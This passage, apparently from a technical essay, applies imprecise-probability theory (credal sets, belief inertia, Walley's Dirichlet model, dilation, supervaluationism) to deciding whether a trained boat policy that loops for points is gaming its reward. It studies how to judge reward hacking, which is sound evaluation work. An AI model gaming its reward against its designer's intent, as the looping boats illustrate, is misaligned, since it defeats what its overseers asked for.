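Making the set smaller doesn't help if relabelling must still leave it unchanged. Suppose that no smooth relabelling of the range of L changes the set, and that the set contains at least one smooth density that is positive everywhere. Every such density is uniform under some label, as we saw earlier, so a relabelling can turn any of them into any other, and the set must contain them all. If a policy is poor on one stretch of the range and not on another, its poor share takes every value strictly between 0 and 1 across these densities, and the verdict is undetermined. So a judge who wants verdicts beyond the near-unanimous ones has to favour some labels over others, and needs a reason to.

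### Labels that someone has grounds for

One could reply that the judge should include the uniform measure for every label that somebody has grounds to use, and leave out the contrived ones. Adding a measure can only widen the range of poor shares, so it can turn a definite verdict into "undetermined" but can't turn "gaming" into "not gaming". A judge who includes too many measures will therefore return "undetermined" too often, but any definite verdict will still hold if some of the measures are removed.

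We can test this reply on two boats from the previous section. Under every mixture of the uniform measures on L and 1/L, the boat that loops for 1.06 units of points counts as gaming and the boat that loops for 12 units does not.

| Uniform in | Poor share, 1.06 units | Poor share, 12 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1/L² | over 99.9% | 69.8% |
| 1/L | over 99.9% | 45.1% |
| L | 83.3% | 0.2% |
| L² | 69.4% | under 0.1% |
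| L³ | 57.9% | under 0.1% |
| L⁴ | 48.2% | under 0.1% |

The verdict against the 1.06 boat holds for the square and cube of L and fails only at the fourth power. The verdict in favour of the 12-unit boat is less robust, since adding the uniform measure on 1/L² makes it undetermined. But both verdicts look safe, because the square of an exchange rate is an odd thing to be neutral about. In van Fraassen's cube factory, the square of an edge length is an area, which somebody might well measure, whereas the square of the number of finishes that a run's points are worth doesn't correspond to anything a designer would think about.

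The reply works less well for the original looping boat. The uniform measures on 1/L, w, log L and arctan L all give it a poor share above 76 percent, and only the uniform measure on L gives 24.8 percent. The verdict depends on whether anyone has grounds for using the measure on L. That measure treats the step from 1 finish to 2 as the same size as the step from 18 to 19, which seems wrong for an exchange rate, but a designer who thinks of points as a budget of finishes might disagree. The judge still has to choose, but only whether to accept this one measure.

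### Weights on the measures

Keeping the doubtful measures in the set but giving them less weight still amounts to choosing a single measure, because a weighted average of the poor shares is the poor share under a mixture of the measures. The judge must then defend the weights, and the problem of splitting interpretations returns with labels in place of interpretations. Equal weights on the five uniform measures from the earlier table give looping a poor share of 75.5 percent. Adding the uniform measures on the square root, square and cube of L lowers the average to 54.1 percent, and also adding the fourth power lowers it to 48.1 percent.

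The philosopher Jon Williamson concludes from the regress that we should stop at a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that how far to go is a practical matter, like deciding whether a calculation should include the moon's gravity, which matters for the tides but not for a cannonball's path. By that standard, a judge should use a set when reasonable measures give different verdicts, and must then not average over them.

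Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed an intermediate approach. *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) says that they assign each measure a degree of reliability and take the worst case over the measures that are reliable enough. This approach still uses a set of measures, but someone has to choose the reliability cut-off.

### Evidence that never narrows the range

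Evidence also does little to narrow a very wide set of measures. This problem, called belief inertia, can arise even when no measure puts all its weight on one reward. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, imagines an urn in which either all the marbles are green or exactly a tenth of them are. We draw marbles with replacement, and every one is green. Each draw multiplies the odds that the whole urn is green by ten.

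After ten draws, someone who started at even odds reaches ten billion to one, while someone who started at one to ten billion has only reached even odds. If the set contains every starting probability strictly between 0 and 1, the updated probabilities still cover that whole range after any number of draws. Rinard points out that the range would still run from 0 to 1 after four billion green marbles.

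Excluding extreme starting probabilities isn't enough to fix this, as Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, proves for a coin of unknown bias. His proof uses beta priors, which work as if we had already seen α heads and β tails. The probability of heads starts at α/(α + β), and after y heads in n flips it is

(α + y) / (α + β + n)

Suppose we allow only priors that start between 10 and 90 percent, and then see 500 heads in 1,000 flips. A prior with α = 8,300 and β = 1,700 starts at 83 percent and ends at 8,800/11,000, or 80 percent. Similar priors end at any other value between 10 and 90 percent, so the range never narrows.

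Vallinder suggests that learning becomes possible if we require the ratio of α to β to lie between 1/m and m for some number m. This seems to be a slip, because the ratio limits only where a prior starts, and his own theorem shows that this is not enough. The stubborn prior above has a ratio of about 4.9, so the set still includes it when m is 9. We need to limit the sum α + β instead, since it determines how hard a prior is to move. If the sum is at most 20, the same 1,000 flips bring every prior to between 49.0 and 51.0 percent.

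### Walley's bag of marbles

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model fixes this sum. Walley, in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, considers a bag of marbles whose colours we don't know in advance. Since we can't list the possible colours, he argues, our conclusions shouldn't depend on how we divide them into categories. The model allows every way of distributing s imaginary observations among the categories. If n_k of n real observations fall in category k, the probability that the next one does so ranges from

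n_k / (n + s) to (n_k + s) / (n + s)

At the lower end none of the imaginary observations fall in the category, and at the upper end they all do. The number of categories doesn't appear in the formula.

Bernard (2006, *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*) gives a sequence of marbles drawn from a bag, blue, green, blue, blue, green, red, and asks for the probability that the next marble is red. An ordinary prior that adds one imaginary marble to each category gives 25 percent if the categories are red and not red, 22.2 percent if they are red, blue and green, and 20 percent if "any other colour" is added as a fourth. The imprecise model with s = 1 gives a range of 14.3 to 28.6 percent in all three cases.

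A judge could use the model if many designers had built similar races. Suppose the judge knows what six of them wanted, and looping is poor under the rewards of four. It no longer matters whether the judge sorts their intentions into three readings or five. But s still matters:

| s | Lower share for the next designer | Upper share | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.1% | 71.4% | gaming |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | undetermined |

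Both are common values of s, and the judge can't use the data to choose between them. Still, a single number chosen once for all cases is easier to defend than a label chosen for each race.

A more serious limitation is that the model needs error-free observations of what designers want. With no observations the range is 0 to 1, and a single designer supplies only one intention. Even a tiny chance of recording an intention wrongly stops the model from learning. The set contains priors that put almost all their probability on looping never being poor. One correct record of a designer for whom it is poor would refute them, but if records can be wrong, then for any number of such records the set contains a prior extreme enough that they are all still probably errors. The same holds for priors that put almost all their probability on looping always being poor, so the range stays at 0 to 1.

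### Evidence that widens the range

Evidence can also make a set of measures less informative, an effect called dilation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from the philosopher Roger White. Let X be a statement you know nothing about. Someone who knows whether X is true takes a fair coin and writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side, and the other on the tails side. They hide which side is heads and toss the coin, which lands with "X" showing.

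If X has probability x, the probability that "X" shows with heads is x/2, and with tails (1 − x)/2. Once "X" shows, the probability of heads is therefore x. Since x could be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of heads goes from exactly one half to that whole range. The same happens if "not X" shows.

A judge can face this problem in a more ordinary case. Suppose looping does poorly under 60 percent of the admissible rewards by every measure in the set, so the verdict is "gaming". A former colleague of the designer then tells the judge whether the designer would reject looping. The judge thinks such a report is right between 40 and 90 percent of the time, whether it says yes or no.

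| Colleague's report | Poor share if 40% reliable | Poor share if 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| The designer would reject looping | 50.0% | 93.1% |
| The designer would accept looping | 69.2% | 14.3% |

Either report makes the verdict undetermined. White argues that something must be wrong with a state of belief like this, because if you know that your probability will spread out whatever you learn, it should be spread out already. By the same reasoning, the judge should withdraw the verdict before the colleague speaks.

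Defenders of sets answer that the two reports lead to different sets, even though the ranges look alike. The measure with 90 percent reliability gives 93.1 percent after one report and 14.3 percent after the other, and its average, weighted by the probability of each report, is still 60 percent. Each measure in the set is updated in the ordinary way. Eva and Stern also show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion arise in a much broader class of theories, so dilation isn't peculiar to sets of probabilities. Bradley and Steele explore two ways to avoid dilation in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, changing how the set responds to evidence or restricting which sets count as reasonable.

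A simpler remedy is for the judge to find out more about the colleague. If the judge learns that the colleague's reports are right at least 60 percent of the time, the range after a report of "would reject looping" is 69.2 to 93.1 percent, and the verdict is again "gaming".

### Which objections matter to a judge

Philosophers mostly argue about whether a rational person can have imprecise beliefs, and a judge needs only some of what they say. The philosopher James Joyce defends imprecise beliefs because he thinks belief should match the evidence. Suppose one urn holds 50 black and 50 white marbles, and another holds 100 black or white marbles in unknown proportions. Assigning a probability of one half to drawing a black marble from either urn treats them alike, although only the first urn gives us evidence for that number. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses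 his pair of bets, which together guarantee a gain, to argue that perfectly rational agents always have exact probabilities. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that he assumes too much about how a rational person handles a sequence of choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga's argument, if it worked, would also show that no two goods are ever incommensurable.

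This exchange matters little for classification. Elga's bets cause trouble because their payoffs add up, but labels have no payoffs. Calling two boats undetermined has no consequences until somebody acts on the labels. The choices that Daniel Ellsberg described, which defenders of imprecise belief often cite, also matter little here. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single probability fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be likelier than blue and the second requires the reverse. This is a reason to use sets to describe people's bets, but it isn't evidence about how to weigh a designer's possible intentions.

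Rinard's other objection does bear on classification. Suppose one urn contains only green marbles and you know nothing about the colours in another. You should clearly be more confident of drawing green from the first. But if your set includes a measure that gives green probability 1 for both urns, the measures don't all agree that green is more likely from the first. The judge faces the same difficulty with the set of all measures. The 1.06 boat is poor for nearly every L and the 12-unit boat for hardly any, yet a measure concentrated at L = 1/20 gives both a poor share of 1. If the judge can't say that the 1.06 boat is more suspicious, the set is too wide. Rinard concludes that there are constraints even when there is no evidence.

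Inertia matters for the same reason. Joyce accepts it in cases of complete ignorance, where we have no views about how evidence should change our minds. Vallinder argues that the problem spreads to nearly all beliefs if the set must include every measure the evidence allows. To avoid this, we have to exclude some of those measures. That goes beyond the evidence, which was Joyce's objection to precise probabilities. Vallinder suggests that we either accept that the starting set is largely subjective or add more structure, such as weights that change with the evidence. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, adds that inertia can make beliefs depend on whether we thought of a possibility before or after the evidence came in, which should worry a judge who notices a new reading of the brief halfway through an inquiry.

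The philosopher Seamus Bradley is more optimistic. He judges theories of belief by whether they are coherent, allow learning, and are unaffected by irrelevant differences in presentation, and argues that some imprecise probabilities do better on these tests than single probabilities. In Walley's model, for example, a set of probabilities can learn from data without depending on how we divide the categories, at least when the observations are free of error.

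### What "undetermined" means

A verdict may be undetermined only because the judge doesn't know the designer's rate of exchange. But if the designer never settled on one, "undetermined" may be the right answer no matter how much the judge learns.

Supervaluationism is a standard philosophical treatment of statements that are neither definitely true nor definitely false, and Rinard applies it to belief. A vague word such as "red" can be made precise in many admissible ways. A statement that uses the word is determinately true if it is true on all of them, and indeterminate if it is true on only some.

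If the designer's intent is vague, the admissible rewards are the obvious ways to make it precise. Supervaluationism then gives the unanimity test, which needs no measure. Under this test, looping determinately falls short of the designer's intent only if it is poor under every admissible reward. It is indeterminate whether the 1.06 boat falls short, because it does poorly under some admissible rewards but not others.

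The three-way verdict also makes the word "most" precise. Each measure in the credal set gives one precise meaning to "most admissible rewards". On every measure, the 1.06 boat does poorly under most rewards, so it determinately meets our definition of gaming, even though it doesn't determinately fall short of what the designer wanted. These two claims are consistent, but a judge who reports "gaming" should make clear which one the verdict supports.

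This also gives the judge a way to think about the set's boundary. Any exact boundary between admissible and inadmissible probabilities will be wrong somewhere. Rinard compares the problem to shades of red, where no shade is the first that is no longer clearly red. She proposes using an interval only to rule out the values outside it, without claiming anything about the values inside. Many intervals can then be accurate, some more specific than others. A judge could likewise say that the credal set leaves out only clearly unreasonable measures. A definite verdict then holds wherever the true boundary lies. An undetermined verdict is less informative, because a narrower set might have decided the case.

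The two readings also differ in what the judge should do next. If the designer has a definite intent, the judge can learn it by asking, and it makes sense to weigh the harm of wrongly clearing the boat of gaming against the harm of wrongly accusing it. If the intent is unsettled, the designer can only answer by making a decision. The judge can apply that decision to the next race, but it doesn't show that the boat was gaming all along, and neither label was a mistake before the designer decided.

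### One declared measure

A judge might prefer to declare one measure before seeing the policy, admit that it is subjective, and apply it to every case. Vallinder's argument gives this approach some support, because if the choice of a set is also largely subjective, sets lose much of their advantage over a single, openly subjective measure.

A declared measure is also easier to audit than it looks. In the example, the only feature of the measure that affects the verdict is its median, the value of L with half the weight on each side. Each looping boat is poor below some boundary value of L and not poor above it, so its poor share is above one half exactly when that boundary is above the median.

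| Uniform in | Median L | Looping is gaming if it collects less than |
|---|---|---|
| L | 10.025 | 1.10 units |
| w, log L or arctan L | 1 | 2 units |
| 1/L | 0.0998 | 11.03 units |

Three of the five measures always agree about these boats, even though their poor shares differ. A judge who declares any of the three has in effect announced that a boat that fails to finish is gaming unless it at least doubles an ordinary run's points. A designer can understand that rule and object to it before anybody trains a boat. (With three or more features the rewards no longer lie along a line, so an auditor can't reduce the measure to one median.)

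Predictions from a single measure are also easier to score. If designers later say what they wanted, we can check whether looping was poor in about 77 percent of the cases where the judge gave it a share of 77 percent. Statisticians prefer strictly proper scoring rules, under which forecasters expect their best score only if they report what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof that no scoring rule that gives a single number can be strictly proper for sets of probabilities.

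A judge who uses a declared measure can reach a verdict on the original looping boat without seeing that another ordinary label would reverse it. The judge can fix this weakness by publishing the limits from the contamination and density-ratio tests along with the share. For routine comparisons of many policies, this approach seems better than using a set of measures that leaves most of the policies undetermined. But a serious accusation against one policy should rest on a verdict that also holds under the measures a critic would choose.

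A set of measures, like a single measure, needs to be declared in advance, because someone who has already seen the boats can choose the set to get the verdict they want. They can protect the 1.06 boat by adding the uniform measure on the fourth power of L, or condemn the original looping boat by leaving out the uniform measure on L.
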